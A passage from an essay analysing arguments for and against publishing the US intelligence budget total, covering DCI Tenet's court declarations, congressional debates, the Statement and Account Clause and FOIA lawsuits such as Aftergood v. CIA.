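2. A country that learns of an intelligence system can often counter it quickly, simply because it knows that the system exists.
3. Budget figures can reveal that a system exists.
4. The government should therefore protect intelligence budgets more closely than military ones.

The contrast between the first two premises is sound. A bomber still works after an enemy learns its price, but a government that discovers one of its telephone lines is tapped can stop using that line the same day. This helps explain how the United States could publish so much about its weapons spending while keeping the intelligence total secret.

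The third premise is harder to apply to a total. The committee was writing about "budget disclosure" in general, and a budget line for a named program could reveal that the program exists. A total can do so only if someone can trace a change in it to a new system. Exposure is more harmful because intelligence systems are fragile, but their fragility doesn't make a total more likely to expose them.

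### Finding the hidden money

Tenet's argument about sources and methods concerned the places in other agencies' budgets where Congress hides intelligence money.

1. The federal budget has a limited number of places where intelligence money could be.
2. A skilled analyst can pick out the budget lines that look suspicious and add them up to make a hypothetical intelligence budget.
3. An official total lets the analyst test that budget, and each further total allows another test.
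4. An analyst whose hypothetical budget passes these tests may have found where the money is hidden.
5. The secret transfer of money to the CIA is itself an intelligence method, which the DCI must protect.
6. The DCI must therefore withhold the total.

An analyst with 20 suspicious budget lines, for example, has more than a million possible combinations to consider. The first official total rules out every combination that does not add up to roughly the right amount. If the money stays in the same lines the next year, the second total rules out many of the remaining combinations. This is why Tenet emphasized repeated disclosures.

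The CIA gave the court a hypothetical budget of this kind in the 1999 case. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists wrote it, according to *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* (Martin, 1999), the brief that the Federation's lawyer filed in May. The Federation also suggested that the government would not need to scatter the money once the total was public. The CIA replied that the government would still need to do so, because the scattering was meant to protect secret programs and the ways of moving money between agencies.

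Martin pointed out that in the mid-1990s the CIA had twice accepted that the legal protection for sources and methods did not cover the total, and had apologized for claiming otherwise. The CIA's lawyers answered that it had not released any totals then, so nobody could yet have compared several of them. That explanation fits Tenet's argument, but it limits the argument to an objection to releasing a series of totals. Even with a series, comparing totals works only if the hidden money stays in much the same places from year to year and makes up a predictable share of the lines that contain it.

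### Self-assessment and freed analysts

Tenet also argued that the total would show foreign governments how the United States rated its own intelligence.

1. If Congress raises the appropriation, it has judged that existing programs are less than adequate. If it cuts the appropriation, it has judged that they are more than adequate. If it makes no change, it has judged that they are just adequate.
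2. The size of the change shows how far from adequate Congress thinks they are.
3. Foreign governments can use this assessment to decide where to direct their efforts against US intelligence.
4. Publishing the total would therefore help them frustrate US collection.

The first premise is false. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to DCI Tenet* gives the example of a budget of 100 programs in which Congress cuts 99 and raises the last one enough to keep the total the same. By Tenet's reasoning, the unchanged total would mean that Congress judged US intelligence just adequate, even though it had changed every program. Small increases for inflation could also add hundreds of millions of dollars to the total without any change in what Congress thought. The total also changes when the Pentagon starts or stops classifying a program as tactical intelligence.

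Foreign governments also had much better sources of this information. Martin noted that intelligence chiefs described their agencies' strengths and weaknesses in public testimony every year. When Congress added money for fiscal 1999, House Speaker Newt Gingrich said that earlier cuts had hurt espionage, analysis and the development of new collection technology. A foreign government could learn far more from that statement than from the size of the increase. The CIA could still reply that officials spoke so freely only because the amounts were secret, but that reply repeats the argument about public debate and does not show that the total contains a useful assessment.

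Tenet's argument about foreign analysts was simpler.

1. No government has unlimited intelligence resources.
2. Some governments use part of theirs to find out how much the United States spends on intelligence.
3. If the United States published the total, those governments could move some of these people to other work against it.
4. Publication would therefore damage US security.

Martin treated this argument as another claim that foreign governments could deduce something more specific from the total, but it requires only that they now spend effort on finding the total. The Federation's *Rebuttal* gives a better answer, that the argument would apply to all disclosure, because any fact the US government publishes saves foreign governments the trouble of finding it out. The same reasoning would justify classifying the defense budget or the number of soldiers in the army.

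The argument that releasing the total would free foreign analysts for other work is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they could piece the total together with other information. If the total makes budget analysis more productive, as Tenet claimed, foreign services have a reason to assign more people to it. Tenet said that they wanted to know both how much the US spends and what it spends the money on, and the total would answer only a small part of that. He gave no public estimate of how many analysts its release would free. It might free some, but nothing in his public declarations suggests that the number would be large enough to matter.

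### One number leading to the next

Woolsey's objection, which he made to the House Intelligence Committee in March 1993, did not require foreign analysts to deduce anything from the total.

1. A single number means nothing to the public until people know what it pays for.
2. A proposal to raise or cut that number would therefore start a public debate about the programs behind it.
3. Officials and members of Congress would release details of those programs in the course of the debate.
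4. Foreign governments would learn whatever the American public learned, because the country has no "electronic or data fence" around it.
5. Publishing the total would therefore lead to the release of information that does real damage.

Woolsey repeated the argument in February 1994, saying that the details would educate the rulers of North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya about US plans. Hernandez's *Declassifying the CIA Budget* reports that Woolsey thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to defend particular items in public without putting sources and methods at risk. He added that this could damage relations with foreign intelligence services. The *Congressional Report, Tuesday, February 22* (1994) records that Larry Combest, then the committee's senior Republican, called disclosure "the first step down a road to disaster." Of the former CIA directors who testified at the hearings,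 only Turner supported releasing the total.

Woolsey thought a single number communicated "really nothing", while Tenet thought it could help an enemy. But both could be right, because a figure that means little to an ordinary citizen may still be useful to an analyst who has spent years collecting other figures.

Woolsey's argument depends on the prediction that Congress and the agencies could not publish a total and then refuse to release more detail. Tenet did not use this argument in either declaration. He had promised in 1997 to release nothing more detailed than the total, so he would have had trouble swearing that publishing it must lead to further disclosure.

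### Why 1998 was safe and 1999 was not

In his December 1998 declaration, Tenet had to explain why he had released the totals for 1997 and 1998 despite these dangers. He thought the second release was safe because the total had risen by less than 0.4 percent since 1997, and he thought nobody could connect so small an increase with a particular program. Press reports at the time also contained nothing that would have helped anyone do so.

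Tenet said the situation had changed by the end of that year. Congress had since passed a supplemental appropriation for 1998, the regular appropriation for 1999 and an emergency supplemental for 1999, and the president had submitted the 1999 request. The press had published information about each of these, some of it accurate. For fiscal 2002 Tenet gave further reasons: the United States was at war with terrorist groups, tensions were growing in the Middle East, and he had released new information about the CIA's spending on counterterrorism.

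The CIA's lawyers said this showed careful judgment of each case, and repeated Tenet's point about a third consecutive total. A federal judge accepted Tenet's declaration and dismissed the lawsuit in November 1999, as Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *The Lessons of Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (2000) reported.

Tenet's position was consistent with his argument about tracing changes, but his other arguments fit the earlier releases less well. If foreign governments can infer from an unchanged appropriation that Congress thinks US intelligence is just adequate, they could already have inferred it from his March 1998 release. Publishing the 1997 and 1998 totals also freed any analysts who had been trying to find them to do other work, and gave foreign services the border of the jigsaw for both years.

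Aftergood told the court in 2003 that the argument about trends could not apply to the 2002 total, because the totals for the years on either side were still secret, according to a declaration published by the Federation of American Scientists. A foreign service could have compared 2002 with 1998, but it would have had to guess how much of the change came in each of the four years. Tenet's case for keeping the 2002 total secret therefore depended much less on trends than on the argument that the total could be pieced together with other information.

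Releasing the total only when it has barely changed also has a practical weakness, because once officials have said they will withhold figures that show a trend, a refusal suggests a trend. By May 1999 the press was reporting that the 1999 budget was around $29 billion, about 9 percent more than the year before, and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee had publicly called the increase sharp. Tenet's refusal kept the exact figure secret but made those reports easier to believe.

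Martin argued that the CIA was acting in bad faith to prevent a public debate about the increase. The CIA's lawyers replied that if the press had reported a cut, the Federation would have accused the agency of hiding the cut. The lawyers were probably right, and the increase alone does not prove a bad motive. But under Tenet's approach, the government would release the total when Congress had left it almost unchanged and withhold it after a large change that voters might want to question.

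## The case for publishing the total

Most of the arguments for publishing the total date from the 1970s, long before Tenet made the case against it. Their proponents disagreed about why the figure mattered and what the government should publish next. Several of the arguments could be wrong without weakening the others.

### An account of public money

The Church Committee held in 1976 that citizens have a right to know how the government spends their money, so anyone who wants to hide the amount must justify hiding it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) took the same position in explaining the committee's recommendation to publish the total, which passed by one vote. It said opponents had to prove that disclosure "would clearly be damaging", not just that the figure would be useless.

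Dan Glickman applied the principle after the Cold War, when he chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying in 1994 that, without a national security justification, secrecy served only "to prevent the American taxpayer from knowing how much money is spent on intelligence."

By this argument, the public is entitled to see the total even if nobody finds it helpful, just as a customer is entitled to see a bill she can't check.

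Opponents answered that Congress already reviewed intelligence spending on the public's behalf. Senator William Hathaway, a Maine Democrat who presided over the 1977 hearings, noted that about 50 members of Congress had access to the details of the intelligence budget. But the Church Committee had argued that public accounts exist partly so that voters can check Congress itself. The Senate committee added that Congress and the executive branch might secretly agree on spending, and that the public could judge both only if it knew what they had agreed to.

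The principle does not explain why the government should owe citizens only the total. The Church Committee seems to have recognized this, because it wrote that publishing a total would "begin to satisfy" the Constitution's requirement that the government publish its accounts.

Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois voted for disclosure in 1977 but rejected the committee's main reason for it. He did not think the Constitution required Congress to wait for clear evidence of damage before keeping a figure secret. He favored publication because he thought it would help national security on balance, by ending some uninformed speculation and reassuring countries that doubted American resolve. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, had told the Senate in 1974 that a large published figure might deter adversaries, and Senator Pastore had replied that a falling figure might embolden them.

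### Criticism needs a figure

Proxmire's main argument was about efficiency. "We only make improvements when we get criticized," he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, according to its hearing record, *Whether Disclosure of Funds Authorized for Intelligence Activities* (1977). He said critics need information to know what they are talking about, and that waste, like corruption, thrives without it.

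Proxmire was thinking of cases where the agencies missed something important, such as a Soviet military buildup. Critics who knew the total could ask why the agencies had spent several billion dollars and given no warning. Senator Walter Huddleston of Kentucky said, for example, that if the CIA's recent energy report proved substantially wrong, people would wonder whether they were getting their money's worth.

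Two Republicans on the committee saw problems with this. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming said that the agencies could rarely show their results in public, so nobody could compare those results with the cost. Richard Lugar of Indiana suggested that the agencies might work hard to keep the total steady while many things changed within it. Proxmire conceded that the figure had "a very limited value", though he still wanted it as a basis for challenging the agencies.

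Wallop's point is more damaging. If the public hears about failures but not successes, a published total will mostly help people who think intelligence costs too much. James Schlesinger, a former DCI and defense secretary, had told the Church Committee that intelligence had no constituency, and that a published total would create pressure in Congress to take "a 15 percent or 20 percent whack at it just for good measure." The committee replied that this was an argument for keeping information from Congress to stop it from using its power over spending. Proxmire said he could recall the Senate approving a percentage cut only once or twice in 20 years.

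The Church Committee also suggested that members of the oversight committees might study the secret budget more closely if they expected a public debate about its size. This is a more plausible way for publication to improve oversight than Proxmire's, because these members can see both what a program costs and what it produces. The effect requires only that they worry about having to defend the total.

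### The inflated defense budget

Hiding intelligence money in other agencies' accounts makes those agencies look more expensive than they are. Representative Evans complained to the House in 1975 that this was "making a secret of something else that should not be a secret." Proxmire said that if Congress published the total, the defense budget would no longer be artificially inflated, and the Church Committee made nearly the same claim.

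Both overstated what a single number could do. A reader who knows the total can work out roughly how much of the defense budget goes to intelligence, but not which budget lines contain the money. Much of the total can reasonably count as defense spending because it pays for the Pentagon's own agencies, such as the NSA. The CIA's money most clearly does not belong in the defense budget, and the total does not show how much that is. To correct the defense accounts, Congress would have to publish the CIA's budget or pass a separate appropriations act for intelligence, as the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004.

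### What intelligence chiefs said about the risk

Several people who had run US intelligence thought the total was fairly safe to release. Schlesinger told a senator at his confirmation hearing that the security concerns about a gross national figure were "minimal", though he worried more about its components. Richard Helms told the Church Committee that publishing a single figure might be "satisfactory" because the sum was so large. Robert Gates had no personal objection in 1991, and John Deutch supported disclosure as DCI.

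Stansfield Turner gave the fullest explanation, at the 1977 hearings. If the government published two or three figures, he said, an adversary could begin to see which collection system the United States relied on most and put its effort into defeating that one. He said the total would show only how much the country cared about intelligence in general, and he did not believe he would gain "a great deal" from knowing the Soviet total. Helms disagreed, testifying that year that he would have found a single figure in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, "enormously helpful".

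Turner was then a cautious supporter. President Carter had directed him not to object if the Senate released the figure, and Turner told the committee that release carried some risk. When a senator asked whether he would be more comfortable, purely as an intelligence officer, keeping the figure secret, he answered, "Oh, yes." He became a more active supporter in the 1990s.

Intelligence chiefs have more reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosure than to play it down, so this testimony is good evidence that the danger was small. It is weaker evidence that publication would do much good. Turner mainly hoped it would increase public confidence in the agencies. He joked that in six months he could add up the cost of everything the newspapers accused him of and show that the budget could not have paid for it.

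The Church Committee also answered the claim that a rise in the CIA's budget would have exposed the U-2 spy plane. To identify the plane, the Soviet government would have needed closely guarded technical information as well as the budget figure. A spy service able to steal that information could surely have found the CIA's total, which many more people knew. This is a good argument against the U-2 example, but a stolen or leaked figure is less reliable than an official one. Huddleston, who supported disclosure, acknowledged "a vast difference" between an adversary reading a number in a book and the government confirming it.

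The 9/11 Commission wrote, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the total "provides little insight into U.S. intelligence sources and methods", and noted that the government already published a great deal of information about military spending. The commission also argued that when even broad categories of spending stay hidden, "it is hard to judge priorities and foster accountability."

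These two claims support different disclosures. The commission's point about risk concerns the topline, which doesn't show priorities within intelligence. To judge those, the public would need the agency totals that the commission also wanted to publish, and Turner's warning about second and third figures applies to them. *Budget Secrecy Preventing Oversight*, a post by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory has a public budget of around $2 billion, which does not reveal how to build a nuclear weapon. The comparison helps a little, but intelligence methods are more fragile than weapon designs.

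### Needless secrets and necessary ones

Another argument for publishing the total is that it could help protect other secrets. If officials classify harmless information, the people who handle secrets may stop taking the label seriously and become careless with dangerous information. Justice Potter Stewart made the general point that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified" in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

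After a judge let Tenet withhold the 1999 intelligence total, the Washington Post's *Cloak Over the CIA Budget* (1999) argued that the same kind of figure could not sensibly be public one year and secret the next, and that by claiming otherwise the CIA invited doubt about its other decisions on secrecy. This was a little unfair to Tenet, because a third total does add information to the first two.

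*Plaintiff's Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Aftergood, 2003) gives a better example. The CIA had released the totals for 1997 and 1998 but was still withholding those for 1947 and 1948, which Aftergood had requested eight years earlier. He argued that no plausible view of national security could make the older figures more sensitive than the newer ones. Tenet's worry about trends does little to justify withholding them, because half a century separates the two pairs of figures.

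The inconsistency continued after the 2007 law. The DNI's office published the total for fiscal 2007, then decided in the summer of 2008 that the total for fiscal 2006 was "properly classified". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intel Budget Disclosure and the Myths of Secrecy* called the intelligence budget a "barometer of the incoherence of official secrecy policy." The office could have said that the 2006 figure would reveal a spending trend, but the law required it to publish the 2008 figure within months, which would reveal one anyway.

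These examples show that officials sometimes kept totals secret without a good reason, but not that this made anyone careless with more important secrets. Neither the editorial nor the Federation's article gives a case in which someone leaked damaging information because they had come to distrust classification over the secrecy of the budget total. The effect is plausible, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of the many other documents that the government classifies unnecessarily.

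### Supporters with different aims

The official bodies that recommended disclosure did not recommend the same thing.

| Body | What it wanted published | Programs covered | Separate agency totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee, 1976 | One total every year | National | Left for a later committee to study |
| Pike Committee, 1976 | A sum for each agency in the president's budget | All agencies involved in intelligence | Yes |
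| Senate Intelligence Committee, 1977 | The appropriation for fiscal 1978 only | National | Left open until the Senate had seen the effects |
| Aspin-Brown Commission, 1996 | The current appropriation and the next request, every year | National and military | No |
| 9/11 Commission, 2004 | The amounts appropriated | National | Yes |

The Aspin-Brown Commission recommended publishing only the totals because it trusted the existing oversight system more than the Senate committee had. Its *Accountability and Oversight* (1996) describes the congressional committees as "surrogates" on whom the public is willing to rely for matters that the government cannot safely disclose. The commission thought the public should at least know what proportion of federal spending went to intelligence, and that disclosing this might help restore confidence in the agencies. It added that Britain and Australia had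 published their intelligence budgets without adverse effects. In 1977, Turner had known of no country that published such a figure.

The Federation of American Scientists thought the commission had been too timid. It agreed that intelligence spending could come down, but it wanted the government to acknowledge each agency's budget. The commission had printed a chart of the agencies' relative funding without dollar amounts. One agency on the chart, the Defense Mapping Agency, had a public budget of about $826 million, and the Federation's *Intelligence Agency Budgets* used that figure to work out the scale and estimate the rest. The Federation meant to show that secrecy about agency budgets was pointless. But the exercise also gives some support to Tenet's claim that one official number can reveal others, although it worked only because the commission had published the proportions.

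Supporters also disagreed about what the public would do with the total. Howard Metzenbaum and Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of central intelligence, could both support disclosure because each thought the public would agree with him. Metzenbaum expected publication to lead to cuts, while Inman told the Senate committee in 1991 that he was prepared to declassify the total and explain to the public why 10 percent of the country's defense effort was "not a bad goal" for national and tactical intelligence combined.

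Supporters of publication agreed less on how to answer the fear that one number would lead to others. Turner thought officials could "hold the line at one figure" almost as easily as they could refuse to publish any. Huddleston called the total "the beginning and the end". But the Senate committee, in its report, welcomed pressure for more detail as a sign of a healthy democracy, and Stevenson objected that the report made the total look like a first step. Representative Ed Koch had told the House in 1975 that any second step would be whatever the House voted for, and asked what was wrong with that.

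Both sides used the Atomic Energy Commission as an example. William Colby, DCI from 1973 to 1976, told Congress that the commission's public weapons budget had grown from one line in 1947 to 15 pages of explanation by 1974. The Church Committee answered that Congress could have stopped this expansion at any point and that the disclosures had not harmed national security. The example supports Koch's position but counts against Turner's confidence that officials could prevent further disclosure.

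### What one number can tell the public

The eight senators who opposed the 1977 recommendation said that a total would be useful to a foreign government with skilled analysts and "meaningless to even generally well-informed members of the public." Colby had similarly said that people could not judge whether the CIA's budget was appropriate unless they knew what the agency produced and how.

The Senate committee replied that the public knew nothing, and that a total would let it weigh intelligence spending against spending on health, education or a particular weapon. Stevenson voted with the majority but disagreed with this argument, because people cannot compare the merits of two kinds of spending if nobody will describe one of them. He was right about merits, since the total cannot show whether another billion dollars would do more good in a hospital or a spy satellite.

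A published total can still correct mistakes about the size of the budget. The *New York Times* put the cost of intelligence at $4 billion in November 1975 and reported a request for $6.2 billion in April 1977. Readers had no official figure to check either number against. Proxmire said he had heard estimates from $1 billion to $10 billion, a range so wide that people at opposite ends of it would hardly be discussing the same policy.

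A published total also lets anyone test a claim like Inman's. The fiscal 2027 requests for national and military intelligence total $131.9 billion, or about 12 percent of the nearly $1.1 trillion in the Senate's defense bill. That is somewhat above his figure of 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because a little of the intelligence money is in other bills, but nobody outside government could have made it while the totals were secret.

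The Senate committee proposed publishing the total for a single year, which would not have allowed comparison over time. Publishing it every year does, but also reveals the trend that worried Tenet. However, a foreign analyst who sees a rise has to find out which program caused it before taking countermeasures, while a voter needs to know only that spending rose to ask why. Lugar asked Turner what he would say if the budget jumped by 30 percent. Turner said that he would refuse to comment on a change of 5 or 8 percent, but that the public would be justified in wanting an explanation for a 30 percent rise.

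## What the Constitution and the courts leave to officials

The Church Committee believed that the Constitution already required the government to publish an intelligence total. It relied on the Statement and Account Clause in Article I, which requires the government to publish, "from time to time," a "regular Statement and Account" of the receipts and spending of "all public Money," with no exception for intelligence. Judges refused to enforce the clause against secret intelligence budgets. If they had enforced it literally, the long fight in Congress over disclosure would have been unnecessary. When people requested the figures under FOIA instead, judges nearly always accepted the CIA's reasons for refusing.

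### "Annually" becomes "from time to time"

George Mason of Virginia proposed the clause on September 14, 1787, in the last week of the Constitutional Convention. He wanted the government to publish an account of its spending every year. According to James Madison's notes, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, Gouverneur Morris objected that this would be impossible in many cases, and Rufus King said it was impracticable to account for "every minute shilling."

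Madison moved to replace "annually" with "from time to time," which he said would require frequent publication but leave enough "to the discretion of the Legislature." He warned that requiring too much would get officials into the habit of doing nothing. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, had called for accounts every six months, but officials often could not meet the deadline and had stopped publishing them. James Wilson, who supported Madison, added that many financial operations "cannot be properly published at certain times." The delegates adopted the change without dissent.

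Judges have since read this exchange in two ways. Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1980), in *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency*, concluded for a federal appeals court that the new wording allowed Congress and the president to keep some spending secret. His best evidence came from Virginia's ratification debates in June 1788, where Mason said that supporters of "from time to time" had wanted it because some matters might require secrecy. Mason accepted secrecy for military operations and foreign negotiations, but not for the money spent on them. Wilkey reasoned that because the Convention had chosen Madison's wording over Mason's, the clause allows secrecy for the money too.

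Justice William O. Douglas had taken the opposite view six years earlier, in his dissent from Chief Justice Burger's Supreme Court opinion in *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974). Douglas thought the change was about timing, because a fixed schedule might lead to no accounts at all. He contrasted the clause on public money, which has no exception for secrecy, with another part of Article I that lets each house of Congress leave out of its published journal anything it judges to require secrecy.

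Madison's recorded reasons support Douglas. In Philadelphia he talked about missed deadlines, and in Virginia he said that accounts published at short intervals would be too incomplete to understand or check for errors. Wilkey also relied on Madison's remark in Virginia about the part of the Constitution that lets the government withhold "what in their judgment may require secrecy." But Madison may well have been talking about the journals, because those words closely match the exception for the journals and he had just mentioned the publication of congressional proceedings.

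Most of Wilkey's other evidence from the debates comes from opponents of the Constitution, who had reason to make it sound alarming. Patrick Henry warned that officials would be able to "conceal what they may think requires secrecy." In New York, a delegate named Smith complained that "from time to time" could mean from century to century. But Madison was present when Mason described the argument for secrecy, and did not deny it in his reply.

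Early government practice gave Wilkey stronger support. In 1790 the first Congress gave President Washington money for people serving abroad and let him leave out of his accounts any spending he thought it unwise to specify. A 1793 law let the president or the secretary of state account for such spending with a certificate, much as the CIA's director does now. In 1811 Congress gave President Madison $100,000 to take possession of parts of Spanish Florida, in an act that stayed secret until 1818.

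This practice supports secrecy about details better than secrecy about totals. The Congressional Research Service points out that many early laws gave the fund's total and hid only how the president spent it. Wilkey replied that the main fund also paid for ordinary diplomacy, so the public still could not tell how much went to spying. The 1811 act did hide an amount, but only for seven years, whereas the CIA's budgets from the 1940s were still secret in 1974.

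### Nobody with a right to sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a particular injury and not just a wrong that affects everyone. This rule stopped the first serious attempt to enforce the clause against the CIA.

In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office for the documents the government published to comply with the clause. The Treasury replied that it published an annual statement of receipts and spending, which had no entry for the CIA. In his next letter, Richardson quoted the CIA Act and asked whether the act cast doubt on the statement's authenticity. When the Treasury declined to ask the attorney general for an opinion on the act, Richardson sued, complaining that the government was asking him "to accept a fraudulent document."

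An appeals court ruled that Richardson could sue, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling five to four in June 1974. Richardson had said that without the CIA's figures he could not follow what the government was doing or vote intelligently. Burger held that this was a "generalized grievance" that he shared with every other member of the public. In 1968 the Court had allowed taxpayers to challenge spending that broke a specific constitutional limit, but Burger said this did not help Richardson because he was challenging a law about reporting, not a tax or an appropriation.

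Burger acknowledged that if Richardson could not bring this case, perhaps nobody could. He took this as a sign that the Constitution left the matter to Congress and the voters. Douglas made the strong objection that voters could already remove members of Congress for any reason, so the clause would add nothing if elections were the only way to enforce it. Under Burger's approach, voters must also judge secret spending without the information they need, although they can still vote against members who want to keep the total secret.

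The majority did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional. In a footnote, Burger called the historical evidence inconclusive, though he thought it suggested that the clause allowed some secrecy. He also wrote that Congress had complete ("plenary") power to require any accounting it thought appropriate, and that it could pass a law giving citizens standing to sue.

In 1977, the appeals court in Washington held in *Harrington v. Bush* that being a member of Congress did not give Representative Harrington standing either. He had challenged the CIA's use of its special funding and reporting rules for activities that he said were illegal.

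FOIA seemed to offer a way around the problem, because it lets anyone sue over a refused request without showing any other injury. Richardson tried it after his defeat and lost because the records were exempt. In 1976 Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, filed a FOIA request for the CIA's fee agreements with outside lawyers and the lawyers' bills. The CIA withheld those for secret work, and Halperin argued that the laws protecting them violated the clause.

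Wilkey ruled that Halperin had no standing to make that argument, because the secrecy affected him no more than anyone else. A person can therefore sue under FOIA for a budget record, but cannot use the clause to challenge a statute that exempts the record.

Wilkey knew that the Supreme Court had decided Richardson's case by one vote and might later narrow the rule. He therefore gave a second, independent reason for ruling against Halperin, based on the clause itself. He held that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to decide "whether, when, and in what detail" to disclose intelligence spending. On this reasoning, disclosure is a political question, which courts have no power to decide, so even a plaintiff with standing would lose.

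That conclusion was broader than the case required. Halperin wanted to see payments to individual lawyers, and Wilkey called spending on specific covert operations some of the most sensitive information in the CIA's budget. A total for all the agencies reveals far less. But lower courts in Washington had to follow Wilkey's decision, and the Supreme Court has not abandoned the rule on standing. Syfert's *United States v. Richardson, 418 U.S. 166 (1974)*, a guide to later citations of the case, shows that the Court quoted Burger's opinion in a case involving the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, a group of doctors.

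### How judges review a refusal

The remaining lawsuits depended on FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. Courts have long accepted the DCI's duty to protect intelligence sources and methods as a reason to use Exemption 3. The CIA has less to prove under that exemption, because it needs to show only that the information relates to sources or methods.

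FOIA requires judges to review an agency's refusal afresh, without assuming the agency was right. But Congress indicated in 1974 that judges should give "substantial weight" to what agencies say about the harm from releasing classified records. This deference usually decides national security cases. An agency wins if its sworn statements are plausible and reasonably specific, and no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith calls them into question.

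Wilkey gave sensible reasons for this in Halperin's case. A prediction of harm is always partly speculative, and a foreign intelligence service that benefits from a disclosure will try to hide the benefit. If judges waited for proof, the damage would already have happened. He also compared small facts to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, as Tenet later did.

The standard is very hard on plaintiffs, though, because they have to contradict a prediction about foreign governments without access to the intelligence behind it, and sometimes without seeing the whole prediction.

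### Judge Hogan's opinion, November 1999

The Federation of American Scientists' 1997 lawsuit ended when the CIA released the total, so it produced no ruling that later plaintiffs could use. Judge Thomas Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the arguments in *Aftergood v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a suit over the president's budget request for fiscal 1999. After reading Tenet's public declaration and two classified ones, he ruled for the CIA under both exemptions on November 12, 1999.

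Hogan held that the Clinton White House's 1996 statement about disclosure did not settle the matter, because the statement was general and Clinton had never ordered the release of the 1999 figures. Clinton could have overruled Tenet or taken away his authority to classify the number, but he had done neither, so the decision was Tenet's.

The Aspin-Brown Commission's recommendation did not help Aftergood either. Hogan noted that its members had no authority to classify information and that neither Congress nor the president had adopted their proposal. The commission had also never considered whether releasing the 1999 figure would be safe in the circumstances Tenet described.

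Hogan counted Tenet's releases of the 1997 and 1998 totals in Tenet's favor, although they looked like better evidence against Tenet's prediction that releasing a total would cause damage. Hogan thought they showed "careful, case-by-case analysis" and a willingness to release figures when possible. He also deferred to Tenet's argument about a third consecutive total.

This was a fair answer to the claim that Tenet had contradicted himself, but it also meant that releasing some totals made it easier to defend withholding the next one. If Tenet had never released a total, the CIA could have defended its refusal as settled policy. Under Hogan's approach, the agency's past releases could do little to help a plaintiff unless they included the number he wanted.

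Hogan accepted that Tenet could not be certain of any damage, but wrote that "the law does not require certainty or a showing of harm." He quoted an earlier decision allowing the CIA to assume that foreign intelligence services are "zealous ferrets." He listed Tenet's predictions about self-assessment, tracing money to programs and freeing foreign analysts, and found that together they met the standard. He did not examine each one separately, so the self-assessment argument counted toward the CIA's case despite its false premise.

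On Exemption 3, Hogan accepted Tenet's claim that repeated totals could help an analyst find where Congress hid the money. He said Aftergood had offered "no conclusive evidence of its implausibility." FOIA puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the agency, but Aftergood lost partly because he had not disproved the agency's theory. The classified declarations may have contained better reasons than the public one, but Aftergood had no way to find out or to answer them.

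### Budgets half a century old

Aftergood next sued for the fiscal 2002 total. Judge Ricardo Urbina, of the same court, ruled for the CIA on February 6, 2004, and refused to reconsider on September 29, according to the list of filings in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS FOIA Lawsuit for Disclosure of 2002 Intelligence Budget Total*. Urbina later explained that he had applied Exemption 3 because intelligence budget information related to the methods of funding intelligence programs. This reasoning was not specific to 2002, so it could cover almost any year's total.

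Aftergood's other case tested that reasoning on older budgets. It first covered 1947 and 1948, and he later expanded it to every year through 1970. He wanted the totals and the budgets of individual agencies. McLaughlin argued that even figures this old could expose the method of hiding the money.

David Barrett, a professor at Villanova University, had already found documents in the public archives of former members of Congress that showed where Congress had hidden the CIA's money for 1953 and 1955. Aftergood (2004) argued in *Plaintiff's Reply to Defendant's Opposition* that the CIA had given up any right to protect the method by letting such papers stay open to the public, and that their publication had done no damage.

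Urbina rejected these arguments on February 9, 2005. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public denied access to CIA's decades-old budget information* (2005), he gave little weight to Aftergood's view that disclosure was harmless, because Congress had entrusted that decision to the CIA's director and "not the plaintiff." The director's prediction prevailed even though the lack of known damage from Barrett's papers was evidence about the method that the CIA said it was protecting. That evidence does not prove that publishing every old budget would be safe.

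Aftergood also relied on the Statement and Account Clause. He asked the court to decide only whether the government must ever publish its accounts, not exactly when. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, supported him with a declaration that "from time to time" cannot mean "never." This claim was narrower than Richardson's and fit Douglas's reading of the 1787 debate well. The oldest of the budgets was 58 years old when Urbina held that the Halperin decision prevented a FOIA plaintiff from raising this claim.

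### The $550 million exception

Aftergood did get one figure, the CIA's 1963 budget of $550 million. It appeared in a September 1965 CIA report, "Cost Reduction Program," which Barrett had found in the National Archives and gave him while the case was under way. A stamp on the report showed that the CIA had approved it for release through its historical review program. The CIA was therefore fighting in court to withhold a figure it had already declassified, apparently without anyone noticing.

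An agency generally loses the right to withhold information that it has officially released. Urbina accepted that this applied to the 1963 figure, but he did not accept that releasing one year's budget meant the CIA could no longer withhold the others. Aftergood had told him that the report also contained the appropriations for 1964, 1965 and 1966, but the ruling covered only 1963. Urbina's February judgment was otherwise in the CIA's favor, and Aftergood had to ask him to amend it. The CIA opposed the request.

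On April 4, Urbina ordered the CIA to disclose the 1963 figure by May 6. According to Secrecy News (2005), this was the first time a court had ordered the release of an intelligence budget figure. The CIA's lawyer confirmed the number on May 4, in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists published. She quoted Urbina's remark that the agency "must disclose to the plaintiff what he already knows."

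*CIA Budget Revealed 42 Years Late* (2005) reported that the budgets for 1962 and 1964 stayed secret. It is hard to see why releasing them would have been more dangerous than releasing the 1963 figure of $550 million, but Urbina did not have to decide whether it was. The CIA could no longer withhold the 1963 figure because of an earlier release it had forgotten, while its prediction of harm was still enough to keep the other two secret.

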